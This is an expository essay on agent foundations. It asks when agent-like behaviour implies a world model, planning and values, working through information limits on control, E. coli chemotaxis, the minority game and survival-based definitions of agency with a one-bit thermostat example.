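Researchers in agent foundations want to know when agent-like behaviour guarantees an agent-like structure, which roughly means a model of the world, a way to plan with it, and a representation of what the agent values. Behaviour does not always guarantee this structure. A lookup table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs can, for a limited time, copy the behaviour of any deterministic agent without modelling, planning or valuing anything.

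However, lookup tables quickly become enormous. With a one-bit input, a table covering 20 steps needs about two million rows, and one covering 100 steps needs more than 10³⁰. One proposal is to consider only policies that have short descriptions and do well in many environments over a long time. This would exclude most tables, and the remaining policies would have to achieve the same successes more compactly, perhaps by modelling and planning.

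The range of environments must be wide, because simple tricks work in narrow ones. For example, keeping to the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops. The ideal theorem would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its length, running time and performance. This isn't yet a precise conjecture, because it needs a definition of "amount of agent structure" that gives a planner a high score and a lookup table a low one. It could also be false if some short program does well in every environment without containing anything like a planner.

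Even if someone proves such a theorem, it probably won't apply to minimal agents. A limit on length excludes lookup tables only when they are longer than the alternatives. The one-bit thermostat's entire policy is a table with two rows, one for "cold" and one for "warm", which is shorter than a planner that would produce the same behaviour.

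## How much can an agent do through a narrow channel?

The one-bit thermostat's table is short because the thermostat stores only the latest reading. An agent with equally narrow channels can do much more if it has memory and enough time.

### Width and total information

Channel width is a rate, so the total information a channel can carry grows with time. A one-bit sensor delivers at most one bit per step, but it can deliver up to a million bits in a million steps.

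The number of possible policies grows far faster. Suppose an agent with one input bit and one output bit acts first, then gets a reading after each action. A deterministic policy over L steps specifies 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L − 1) = 2^L − 1 decisions, with two options each, so there are 2^(2^L − 1) policies. There are 8 policies for two steps, 128 for three, and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ for ten. The thermostat has more policies for three steps, 16,384, because it takes a reading before its first action, which doubles the number of decisions.

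Memory determines how many of these policies an agent can follow. A reactive thermostat can follow only four, however long it runs. A Moore machine with four states has about four million combinations of transitions, outputs and starting state, which is still a tiny fraction of the number of policies available over ten steps.

Memory also lets an agent learn more from a narrow sensor. If all five starting temperatures are equally likely, the thermostat's first reading provides 0.97 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the starting temperature. If the thermostat follows "heat when cold", the second reading adds 0.95 bits on average and the third adds 0.40. The three readings together provide all 2.32 bits, so an agent that remembers them can identify the starting temperature.

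A capable mind can also communicate through a channel that carries one bit at a time. A chess master could send each move as 12 bits, six for the starting square and six for the destination, with two more when a pawn promotes. At one bit per second, a game with forty moves per player would take about sixteen minutes to transmit, which would slow the master's play without making it worse.

For the first few steps, though, an observer couldn't distinguish the master from a lookup table, which needs only seven entries to cover three steps. A narrow channel limits how quickly an agent can show or use its intelligence, but not how intelligent it can be. If the master had only five seconds per move, he or she wouldn't have time to name a square.

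### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An agent usually has limited time to control something, because the world keeps changing while the agent responds. W. Ross Ashby described the resulting limit in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator needs enough variety (the number of different possibilities) in its responses to cancel the variety in the disturbances.

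Suppose the room is at 3, and the weather's effect adds to the heater's. The table shows the temperature one step later. The last column is for a heater with an extra setting that exactly balances the room's normal heat loss.

| Weather | Heater off | Heater on | Heater at half power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cools the room by one | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Has no effect | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Warms the room by one | 3 | 5 | 4 |

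No column contains the same temperature twice. Each response can therefore turn at most one kind of weather into a given temperature, and two responses can do this for at most two kinds. With only "on" and "off", three kinds of weather must lead to at least two different temperatures, even if the regulator knows exactly what the weather is. The general rule, which holds whenever no column repeats an outcome, is

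number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so each bit of variety in the responses can cancel at most one bit of variety in the disturbances.

The best on-off regulator for the comfort band heats only when the weather cools the room. The temperature then ends at 3, 2 or 3, depending on the weather, which is always within the band from 2 to 3. Holding the room at exactly 3 requires all three settings and a sensor that distinguishes all three kinds of weather. With a one-bit sensor, a reactive regulator can use at most two settings, one for each reading, so a third doesn't help.

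The ordinary room breaks the column rule at the ends of its temperature range. When the heater is on, a room at 4 and a room at 5 both end at 5, so a heater stuck on reduces five possible temperatures to four in a single step, without a sensor. A more general law has to allow for reductions like this, which require no information.

### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved such a law in 2000, using entropy to measure variety. They compared open-loop control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, with closed-loop control, in which it uses feedback. Their limit is

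entropy removed with feedback ≤ ΔH_open^max + I(X; C)

Here X is the system's state, C is the controller's state, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between them before the controller acts. The other term is easy to misread. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define it as

ΔH_open^max = max over p_X ∈ P and c ∈ C of ΔH_open^c

This is the largest fall in entropy that any single fixed action c can cause, "over any input distribution chosen in the set P of all probability distributions". The input distribution that gives this maximum may differ from the one the controller faces.

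In the proof, a feedback controller is a collection of open-loop controllers, one for each reading. Given the reading, the system's entropy is lower by I(X; C) on average. The controller then takes the action fixed for that reading, which can lower the entropy by at most ΔH_open^max more. An observer who doesn't know the reading is at least as uncertain about the result as one who does, so the total fall in entropy can't exceed the sum of the two terms.

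We can check this with one step of the thermostat. From a uniform start, the room's entropy is 2.32 bits. After one step of "heat when cold", the temperature is 2 or 3 with probability 2/5 each and 4 with probability 1/5, so the entropy falls to 1.52 bits. The thermostat has therefore removed 0.80 bits, while "always on" removes 0.40 bits from the same start. The sensor carries 0.97 bits.

If the room is equally likely to be at 4 or 5, turning the heater on takes it to 5 in either case and removes 1 bit of uncertainty. No fixed setting takes more than two temperatures to the same one in a single step, so the open-loop term is exactly 1 bit. The limit is therefore 1.97 bits, and the thermostat is well below it.

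Sensing lets the thermostat remove 0.40 bits more entropy than "always on", using 0.97 bits of information. Touchette and Lloyd call this ratio, about 0.41 here, the controller's efficiency. It understates the sensor's contribution because "always on" removes entropy by pushing rooms together at the top of the range. "Heat when cold" never does this, so all 0.80 bits it removes come from the sensor. The sensor's other 0.17 bits don't reduce the entropy because the final temperature still depends partly on the reading. For example, only a room that read warm can end at 4.

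People often summarise the theorem by saying that each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy. This can be false if "extra" means compared with open-loop control from the same start. Consider a machine with four equally likely positions and two buttons:

- Button A moves the machine from 2 to 1 and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- Button B moves it from 3 or 4 to 1, from 1 to 3, and from 2 to 4.

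Without a sensor, either button removes half a bit of uncertainty about the machine's position. If a one-bit sensor shows whether the machine is in the first two positions or the last two, the controller can always choose the button that takes it to position 1. This removes all 2 bits, which is 1.5 bits more than without the sensor. The sensor provides one bit of information, so the efficiency is 1.5. The exact theorem still holds. Button A can remove 1 bit when the machine is equally likely to be at 1 or 2, and adding the sensor's 1 bit gives a limit of 2 bits, which the controller reaches.

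### Order is not success

Less entropy doesn't always mean better control. Here is how much each reactive policy removes from a uniform start:

| Policy | After one step | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 0.80 bits | 1.35 bits |
| Heat when warm | 0.80 bits | 1.35 bits |
| Always on | 0.40 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Always off | 0.40 bits | 2.32 bits |

At the third step, a heater stuck on overtakes the thermostat in removing uncertainty. After four steps, every room is at 5 and no uncertainty remains. The thermostat's rooms keep alternating between 2 and 3, and a room's temperature at any step depends on where it started. This leaves 0.97 bits of entropy, which don't matter to anyone who is comfortable at both temperatures. The rule "heat when warm" takes every room out of the comfort band, yet it does exactly as well on this measure as "heat when cold".

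Touchette and Lloyd presented low entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control. One can also replace entropy with a cost that reflects what people want, such as the squared distance from a target temperature, though someone still has to choose the target. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to general convex costs, which include squared distance.

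*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states explicitly that the limit applies to one round of sensing and acting. Adding up the thermostat's 0.97 bits at every step would overstate what its sensor contributes, because later readings partly repeat earlier ones. Touchette and Lloyd's version for continuing control counts only the new information in each reading, given the controller's history. The thermostat's readings contain no new information after the third unless something disturbs the room, such as a gust of cold air.

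### The data-rate theorem

In some systems, small errors grow, so a controller needs new information at every step. Suppose a quantity triples each step unless a controller corrects it, and the controller's estimate places the value within an interval one unit wide. One step later, the interval is three units wide. A one-bit report can only narrow it to one half, which is 1.5 units wide. After ten rounds, the interval is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, units wide. The controller can shift the quantity by any amount, but it lacks the information to choose the right amount.

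With two bits per step, the controller can divide the interval into quarters, and the uncertainty shrinks to 3/4 of its previous width each time. It can also get by with slightly less:

| Bits sent in each repeating cycle | Average bits per step | Change in uncertainty per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | × 3/2 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | × 9/8 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | × 27/32 |
| 2 | 2 | × 3/4 |

An agent needs more than log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per step to control a quantity that would otherwise triple each step. This is a simple case of the data-rate theorem, which Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, established in the early 2000s. In general, holding a single quantity steady takes more than log₂ a bits per step if it would otherwise grow by a factor of a each step, so a one-bit channel is enough only if the quantity would less than double.

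The chess master could make up for a narrow channel by taking more time, but the tripling quantity keeps growing in the meantime. With only a one-bit line, even a system with unlimited memory and computing power would lose control of it, just as a simple machine would.

Touchette and Lloyd reached a similar result in 2000 for chaotic systems, in which nearby states move apart. If the states separate by a factor of at least 2^λ per step under every available action, the controller needs at least λ bits per measurement to stop the entropy from growing. In a later simulation, they controlled a chaotic sequence in which each number x is followed by 3.7825x(1 − x), by slightly adjusting the multiplier 3.7825. They switched the control on at step 50, and it held the sequence near 0.7355 until they switched it off at step 150, when the chaos returned at once. Errors near that point grow by a factor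 of about 1.78 per step, so by the data-rate theorem, holding the sequence there takes more than 0.83 bits per step, and one bit would be just enough in principle.

The thermostat's room is much easier to control. The temperatures of two rooms with the same heater setting never move further apart, so a is at most 1 and the theorem requires no information. A timer can therefore keep an undisturbed room in the comfort band without a sensor.

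### How little information *E. coli* uses

Real organisms can manage with narrow channels. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis, by alternating between runs, in which it swims roughly straight, and tumbles, which turn it in a random direction. The cell is too small to compare food concentrations reliably between its two ends, so it compares them over time as it swims. If the concentration is rising, it tends to run for longer before the next tumble.

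In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how much information the cells get about these changes. They tracked swimming cells to find out what signals the cells experience. Then they fixed other cells in place, changed the concentration around them by 10%, and used fluorescence to record the response of an enzyme just behind the receptors. They also recorded how much the enzyme's activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed constant.

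The information rate was 0.22 bits per second times the square of the gradient's steepness, measured per millimetre. In the gentle gradients used for the swimming tests, the rate was between 0.002 and 0.035 bits per second. A run lasts about a second, so the cell decides when to tumble with at most a few hundredths of the one bit it would need to know for certain whether the concentration is rising.

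A narrow channel can be enough because small advantages add up over many steps. If a walker on a line steps in the right direction 55% of the time, each step uses only about 0.007 bits of information about that direction, but after 1,000 steps the walker is on average 100 steps closer to the goal. Mattingly and colleagues derived the corresponding limit for a cell that runs and tumbles. The cell's maximum climbing speed is proportional to the square root of its information rate, and 0.01 bits per second is enough to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

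The real cells climbed at 66% (±5 percentage points) of the greatest speed possible with the information they had. Because that greatest speed grows with the square root of the information, a cell that used information perfectly could have climbed as fast with 44% as much information. So the real cells use their information well, though a good part of it doesn't help them climb.

The 2021 estimate used an approximation in which signals and noise follow bell curves. In *Path Weight Sampling*, Reinhardt, Tkačik and ten Wolde (2022) developed a way to compute such information rates without this approximation and applied it to a model of chemotaxis with 182 coupled chemical reactions. They found the approximation accurate for shallow gradients. But a model based on earlier literature didn't match the measured information rate, so they concluded that the cell has fewer and larger receptor clusters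 than biologists had thought.

Later work changed the limit that cells are compared with more than the measurement itself. The 66% figure is relative to a cell that uses the same information perfectly, so it doesn't show whether real cells could have collected more. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) compares them with an ideal cell that registers every food molecule arriving at its receptors. It also counts only information about how the concentration is changing now, whereas the 2021 rate included information about past changes that no longer helps the cell climb.

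By this standard, *E. coli* does badly. In very shallow gradients, it gets at most about 1.4% of the information that the arriving molecules carry. The figure rises to about 10% in the steepest gradient considered, mainly because an ideal cell gains less from further information there. Since speed scales with the square root of information, an ideal cell would climb about three times as fast as *E. coli* in the steepest gradient and at least eight times as fast in the shallowest. *E. coli* is limited by noise inside the cell rather than by the random arrival of molecules.

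This contradicts a view that had lasted nearly fifty years, since Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued in 1977 that bacterial sensing was close to the physical limit. They assumed that a cell must reliably determine the gradient's direction within a single run. The simulated cells of Mattingly and colleagues still climbed the gradient when the signal was about 35 times too weak to meet that condition, for the same reason that the walker makes progress.

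A cell that ignores 99% of the available information may still be well adapted. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, a commentary by Endres (2026), points to earlier work suggesting that cells may not need more, including a model in which climbing speed varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. This model is hard to reconcile with simulations in which ideal cells climb several times faster. Endres also calls for biochemically detailed simulations, because the new result relies mainly on information theory. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that the cell may be giving up accuracy for other abilities, such as sensing many chemicals over a wide range of concentrations or staying near a food source after reaching it.

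### Memory in the minority game

*E. coli* compensates for a narrow channel with time. In *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, Wakeling and Bak (2001) varied memory instead, using computer experiments. Their agents played the minority game, in which an odd number of players each choose one of two groups, and everyone in the smaller group wins a point. Each turn, an agent sends one bit (its choice) and receives one new bit (which group won). Agents differ in how many past results they remember.

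A small neural network called a "minibrain" makes each agent's choices. Remembered results activate input neurons, these activate one neuron in a middle layer, and that neuron selects the output. The network changes only after a losing choice, when it weakens the connections it just used by a random amount. This makes a different choice more likely the next time the same results come up.

One extra bit of memory could greatly improve an agent's performance. When Wakeling and Bak put a single agent that remembered three results among 250 that remembered two, it chose correctly about 99.8% of the time, though its channels were no wider than theirs.

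The lone agent does so well because the others crowd together. Suppose a fraction x of identical agents won the last time a particular sequence of results came up. When it comes up again, the winners repeat their choice and about half the losers switch to join them. The remaining losers, a fraction (1 − x)/2 of the population, are now the minority and win. Starting from 1/2, the winning fraction goes to 1/4, then 3/8, then 5/16, and settles at 1/3. These agents therefore win only about a third of the time, compared with almost half if they tossed coins. An agent with a longer memory can learn to predict which choice most of the others will make.

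More memory didn't help without a network large enough to use it. An agent that remembered eight results did no better than chance against 250 agents that remembered four. Eight results can form 256 different sequences, but the agent's middle layer had only 48 neurons. In other games, Wakeling and Bak let one agent remember one more result than its rivals and varied its middle layer from 64 to 256 neurons. They concluded that the size of this layer determined whether and how much the agent could exploit its extra memory. Zimmermann and colleagues' random machines also improved as they gained states, but by much less.

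The advantage also depends on few other agents sharing it. When 251 agents had memories spread evenly from one to eight results, those with longer memories did better, but none won half its games. Each had too many rivals that remembered the same results and reached the same conclusions.

Wakeling and Bak argued that intelligence exists only in relation to an environment and can't be separated from success there, because nobody can predict an agent's success without knowing its competitors. They called this embodiment. An agent's body, including its fixed inputs and outputs, determines which problems it faces and what it can do about them.

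The experiments support the claim about success better than the claim about intelligence. The agent that wins 99.8% of its games against simpler rivals would win about a third in a large population of its own copies, once they had all learned to crowd together. It seems odd to call it less intelligent in that population, because its memory and network are the same. One could instead average its results over many populations, much as Legg and Hutter average over environments. The score would still depend on which populations were chosen, but not on just one of them.

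Wakeling and Bak describe an intelligent system as having three parts, which are fixed inputs and outputs, a way of making decisions, and a fixed mechanism that evaluates whether those decisions succeed. They tentatively add that this evaluation must affect how the system makes decisions. The one-bit thermostat has the first two parts but nothing that registers success, so it doesn't qualify. They treat *E. coli* as having a single strategy that it never revises, but still count it as "minimally intelligent" because a cell whose strategy fails to find food dies.

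## Must a definition of intelligence include survival?

A bacterium that can't find food dies, but a household thermostat lasts as long in a cold room as in a comfortable one. Some biologists and philosophers use this difference to decide which systems have goals of their own.

A definition of intelligence could include survival in four ways. Survival could be the goal every agent pursues, or only a precondition for pursuing other goals. It could be the source of an agent's norms, the standards by which things go well or badly for the agent. Or it could be a test, so that whatever lasts longest counts as most intelligent. People often argue for one of these claims with evidence that supports only another.

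### Viability

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked why learning usually changes an animal's behaviour for the better, and by "better" he meant more likely to keep the animal alive. A kitten meeting its first fire may walk almost into it, but later it learns to sit where it is neither too hot nor too cold. Ashby didn't think activity alone was enough, since a car with a full tank and no driver will probably destroy itself sooner than a parked one.

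Ashby connected survival to what he called essential variables. In a lecture on Ashby's work, Di Paolo (2006) describes them as a closely related set of physiological quantities on which survival depends, such as body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen intake. An organism is viable while these stay within certain limits, and may disintegrate if they don't.

*An Introduction to Cybernetics* defines survival mathematically, using a mouse as the example. Let M₁ to Mₖ be all the states in which the mouse is alive, and let C be some danger. If C turns each of these states into a state on the list, the mouse always survives C. Survival is then a kind of stability, in which a system never leaves a certain set of states. Virgo and colleagues' regulating set meets the same condition, with good states in place of living ones.

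Suppose the one-bit thermostat breaks permanently at certain temperatures. The table shows, for each policy, how many of the safe starting temperatures let the thermostat survive forever.

| Policy | 1 and 5 are fatal | Only 1 is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Always on | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Always off | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Heat when warm | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 |

If extreme heat and extreme cold would both break the thermostat, survival selects the same policy as the comfort band, without anyone having to specify which temperatures are comfortable. If only one extreme would break it, such as cold, "always on" survives as well as "heat when cold" without using the sensor. In an ordinary room, where neither extreme occurs, all four policies tie. Survival therefore tests regulation only when the thermostat has to regulate the temperature to survive.

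### Norms from self-maintenance

A more ambitious claim is that only a system that maintains itself can have norms of its own. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for an agent. It must define itself as an individual, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity according to norms. Together, these define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Even a protocell, a very simple chemical precursor of a living cell, can qualify. Regulation can go well or badly for the protocell because its existence depends on the result, and it doesn't have to want survival or represent it.

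The second condition Barandiaran and colleagues set is that the whole system modulates its exchanges with the environment, though the energy can come from elsewhere. They think gliding can be an action, because the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues had classed a soaring bird as passive because the wind supplies the energy.

They support the first condition with a regress argument. An observer can draw a boundary around a clock or a robot, but the observer is also an individual. If a second observer has to draw the first one's boundary, a third has to draw the second one's, and so on. They conclude that genuine agents must mark themselves off from their surroundings.

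The regress shows that some individuals must exist without an observer to define them, but not that every agent must. A self-maintaining biologist could draw a boundary around a thermostat, and the regress would stop at the biologist. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the thermostat's agency would then depend on the biologist's. That may be right, but whose goal it is is a separate question from how well the thermostat achieves it.

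Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, extends the account from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy and argues that in agents, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. By that standard, the thermostat's cycle between 2 and 3 is an equilibrium rather than a goal.

Virgo and colleagues' idea is to count a state as good if the system still exists in it, which would replace the observer's choice of a good set. For a thermostat that breaks at 1 and 5, the good set would be 2 to 4, close to the comfort band. An ordinary thermostat still exists in every state of the device and the room, so every state would be good, and "heat when warm" would be as good a regulator as "heat when cold".

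The proposal also leaves the observer to decide what counts as the same system still existing, for example when a caterpillar turns into a butterfly or a thermostat gets a new sensor. Virgo and colleagues note that, according to the theory behind this proposal, living things maintain their organisation as well as their physiological variables, and they consider this a challenge to describe mathematically.

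### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle tries to derive a system's other properties from the fact that it persists. A living thing spends nearly all its time in a narrow range of states. A fish, for example, stays in water. States outside that range are improbable for a creature of its kind, which makes them surprising in the technical sense. The surprise of a sensory input is −log₂ of its probability under the system's model of what it normally senses. Free energy is never lower than surprise and is easier to calculate. According to the principle, any system that persists behaves as if it were keeping its free energy low.

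Critics reply that an agent can best avoid surprises by finding a dark room and staying there until it starves. For the thermostat, the equivalent is "always on". The temperature soon reaches 5 and stays there, so someone who knows how often each temperature occurs is then never surprised. Under "heat when cold", the room spends half its time at 2 and half at 3, which gives the same person 1 bit of surprise per step.

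Friston's defenders answer that surprise depends on what a particular creature expects. An animal that expects regular meals would find starving in the dark very surprising. Similarly, if a thermostat's model gave zero probability to every temperature except 2 and 3, a temperature of 5 would be infinitely surprising.

This answers the objection, but it moves the comfort band from the good set to the thermostat's expectations, which still need an explanation. Animals may have suitable expectations because ancestors with worse ones left fewer descendants, while the thermostat has its expectations because an engineer chose the switching point. Low surprise therefore leads to survival only in a system whose expectations already fit the conditions it needs.

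Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to remove the approximations from a 2019 version of the principle. They don't know whether the two results are precisely related.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival to separate meaningful information from mere correlation. Their thought experiment takes many copies of a system, each in its own environment, and swaps the systems at random. The swap leaves the systems and environments themselves unchanged but removes the correlation between them. If the systems then survive less well, the correlation was helping them survive.

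value of information = V(matched) − V(scrambled), both after a time τ

V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The viability function V measures the system's degree of existence. It is the negative of the entropy of p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose entropy because very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate, only about one in 2^46,000,000 arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* is alive. A system whose probability is spread over many states is therefore unlikely to be alive. They admit that low entropy does not guarantee that a system is in a particular set of viable states, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They therefore allow other viability functions, such as the probability of being in a specified set of viable states.

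Their examples show what the method is meant to pick out. A rock moved to a different field is just as intact a year later, and a hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean under cool air is much the same an hour later. But a bird that remembers where it stored food is more likely to die if it wakes up in a different forest.

Scrambling all the information shows whether any of it matters, but not which parts. To identify those parts, one scrambles only some of the distinctions the system makes between states of its environment. The amount of semantic, or meaningful, information is the smallest amount of mutual information that can remain without any change in viability.

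Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate this for a simulated forager. Food is in one of five places in a row, with equal probability, and the forager starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. It eats if it comes within one place of the food, and otherwise soon dies. Its knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But if the food is in any of the three middle places, the forager can eat without moving, so it only needs to distinguish left end, middle and right end. These have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and an entropy of 1.37 bits. The remaining 0.95 bits are meaningless to it. Scrambling everything it knows lowers its viability after five steps by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 for each bit it held.

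The same procedure works on a thermostat that breaks at 1 and 5. It starts at 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and its memory holds the correct reading, which carries 0.92 bits of information. Scrambling replaces this reading with one from a randomly chosen room, but later readings are accurate. Viability in the table is the chance that the thermostat is still intact after one step.

| Policy | Matched | Scrambled | Value |
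|---|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold | 100% | 67% | +33 points |
| Heat when warm | 33% | 67% | −33 points |
| Always on | 67% | 67% | 0 |
| Always off | 67% | 67% | 0 |

Mutual information was the same for "heat when cold" and "heat when warm", but this measure separates them. Every partial scrambling that removes some of the 0.92 bits changes the survival rate of both, so all 0.92 bits are meaningful for both. For "heat when warm", however, the information lowers the survival rate. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

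The result depends on τ, the time at which one checks the devices. After three steps, every "heat when warm" device is broken whether or not anyone scrambled its memory, so the value is 0. Kolchinsky and Wolpert let the researcher choose τ, and suggest somewhere between a tenth of a second and a century for humans.

If only a temperature of 1 is fatal and the room starts anywhere from 2 to 5, "always on" is certain to survive, whether or not its reading is scrambled. "Heat when cold" is also certain to survive when its reading is matched, but survives only 81% of the time when it is scrambled. The measure can therefore distinguish a regulator from a stuck heater when survival alone can't. The regulator scores higher because it depends on its sensor, even though the stuck heater, which doesn't need one, is safer.

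Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. One could then search for the boundaries and timescales that maximise semantic information instead of choosing them by hand, though they leave this search for later work. They concede that the scientist chooses the viability function, but argue that it applies to any physical system and that a system must exist to achieve almost any other goal.

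An ordinary thermostat has no semantic information by this standard, because it lasts just as long with a scrambled memory. This agrees with Jonas, who denied that a torpedo's purpose is its own. But the same calculation works if V is the probability that the temperature is in the comfort band, and the thermostat's information then has value. The calculation measures how much a system's information contributes to V, so the definition includes survival only if V is chosen to measure it.

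### Avoiding ruin for ever

Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to remove the time limit τ. Hutter once called the choice of lifespan the only significant arbitrariness in AIXI, although he and Leike later found another in the reference machine. An agent planning for ten steps may act very differently from one planning for a thousand, and the theory provides no way to determine the right number.

Zimmermann and colleagues take their solution from games that may never end. In John Conway's angel game, an angel jumps around an infinite grid while a devil deletes one square per turn. The angel has no destination and wins by never getting stuck. Conway proved in 1982 that the devil can always trap an angel that moves one square at a time. Mathematicians took another 25 years to prove that an angel with a reach of two squares can escape for ever. The angel's goal is to avoid a state, and that goal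 needs no deadline.

When chance is involved, one can score an action by the probability that the agent avoids ruin for ever. Zimmermann and colleagues illustrate this with an insurance company that collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims of random size at random times. The probability that its capital ever falls below zero is

ψ(u) = (μ ÷ cλ) × e^((μ/c − λ)u)

- u is the starting capital, which is 1 in their example.
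- c is the premium income per unit of time, 0.2.
- μ is the average number of claims per unit of time, 0.5.
- λ is 1 divided by the average size of a claim. The average claim is 0.2, so λ is 5.

The first factor is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 5) = 0.5, and the exponent is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The probability of ruin is 0.5 × e^(−2.5), or about 0.04, so the company survives for ever with probability 0.96. With twice the capital, the probability of ruin would drop to 0.003. The company can survive because its income of 0.2 is double its average payout of 0.1, so its reserves tend to grow and later claims are less likely to ruin it. If its income fell to 0.1, ruin would be certain.

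In a second example, a company invests its capital in either German shares or cash over 302 months from 1990 to 2015. The company holding cash is ahead at first but goes bankrupt in month 273, while the one holding shares is still solvent at the end. This is a single simulated history, and it doesn't show that the company holding shares would survive indefinitely. The premiums also cover only half the average claims, so a company that kept everything in cash was bound to fail eventually.

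The survival score has a more general problem, because most things don't become safer as they age. If the danger at each step never falls below some fixed positive level, however small, the probability of surviving forever is 0. Suppose only temperature 1 is fatal, and one time in ten the heater fails and the room cools by a degree. Starting from 2, "heat when cold" lasts 19 steps on average, while "always on" lasts 8,200 because it warms the room well above the fatal temperature. Both are certain to fail eventually, so both score 0, like the two careless agents in Alexander and Pedersen's Garden of Eden. Average lifespan would separate them, as would the probability of surviving a thousand steps, but the second measure again depends on an arbitrary horizon.

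### The Survival Game

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses survival directly as a measure of intelligence. It describes an imaginary species queueing outside a room that contains a question. Each member goes in and answers. A member that answers wrongly vanishes, and the species survives if any member answers correctly. The paper's test, the Survival Game, counts the failures before the first success, with fewer failures meaning more intelligence.

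They sort subjects into three levels by how quickly large failure counts become rare. If the probability of x failures falls like 1/x^α, then:

| Level | α | Average number of failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 2 or less | Infinite | Infinite |
| Capable | Over 2, up to 3 | Finite | Infinite |
| Autonomous | Over 3 | Finite | Finite |

Zhan and colleagues applied this to AI systems by ranking a system's possible answers from most to least favoured and counting the wrong answers ranked above the right one. On handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was at the Limited level, a basic neural network was Capable, and a network designed for images was close to Autonomous. On harder image tasks, α was about 1.7 or below. Language models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were mostly Limited. By extending the trend, they estimated that a model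 would need 10²⁶ parameters to be Autonomous on general text, and that this would take 70 years. They estimated about 30 years for mathematics, law and coding.

Those forecasts are a poor guide to ability. AI systems already prove major open theorems and finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day. The forecasts mislead partly because of how they were scored. For text, only the next word in the human author's version counted as correct, so good alternatives were marked as failures. In school arithmetic, the models had to give the final number without any working. They did worse on it than on competition problems, where they saw the earlier part of a human solution before predicting each word.

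The three levels also depend on treating very large numbers as infinite. A digit has only ten possible values, so a classifier can fail at most nine times, and the average and variance of its number of failures are always finite. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume that the number of failures counts as infinite when it approaches the number of tries a blind search of every possibility would take.

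That assumption does not hold for minimal agents. A heater with two settings that tries each in turn can fail only once before it finds the right one. Taken literally, the formal criterion makes even a heater that picks its setting by coin toss Autonomous, because it fails once on average, with a variance of 2. But trying every setting also takes one failure, which would make the same heater Limited.

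Despite its name, the Survival Game does not threaten the subject's existence. A model that answers wrongly tries again, as the next member of the queue would. The test measures search efficiency, much as Chis-Ciure and Levin's K does, so it gives no reason to include survival in a definition of intelligence.

### Survival or precedent instead of goals

Several writers on online forums have tried to replace fixed goals with something closer to life. Lewis argued in an article that a system needs goals to be intelligent. When a reader asked about newborn babies, Lewis answered that a baby has no conscious goals, but that crying when hungry and sucking at a nipple make sense if its goal is to stay alive. This behavior would make just as much sense if the baby's goal were milk, or if it had two reflexes and no goal. Lewis withdrew the article's ideas in May 2014 but still considered them an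 interesting framework.

Another proposal replaces goals with precedent, as in a common-law court. In a new situation, an intelligent system does "the same" as in past examples of doing the right thing, and living things inherit their examples from an unbroken line of survivors. This removes the need to specify a final goal, but it leaves open what counts as "the same". If a thermostat's record contains only successes and someone then rewires the heater so that it cools the room, two responses fit that record: switching on when the reading is cold, or doing whatever brings the room back to the middle, which now means staying off. A line of survivors also passes on many habits that never helped anyone survive.

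A third idea, which reverses the free energy principle, is that agents survive by surprising their environments. A heater that switches on and off at random is as surprising as an agent with a one-bit output can be. But if temperatures 1 and 5 are fatal and it starts at 3, it survives only four steps on average.

### Counterexamples on both sides

Lasting a long time requires no intelligence. Rocks do it without sensing anything, and so does Virgo and colleagues' doorstop. In Biehl's similar example, each part of a soap bubble makes the other parts more probable, so the bubble holds together as an entity, but it isn't an agent. These cases show that survival alone isn't a sufficient test of intelligence. They don't count against Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who require information that helps the system to last, or Barandiaran and colleagues, who require active regulation.

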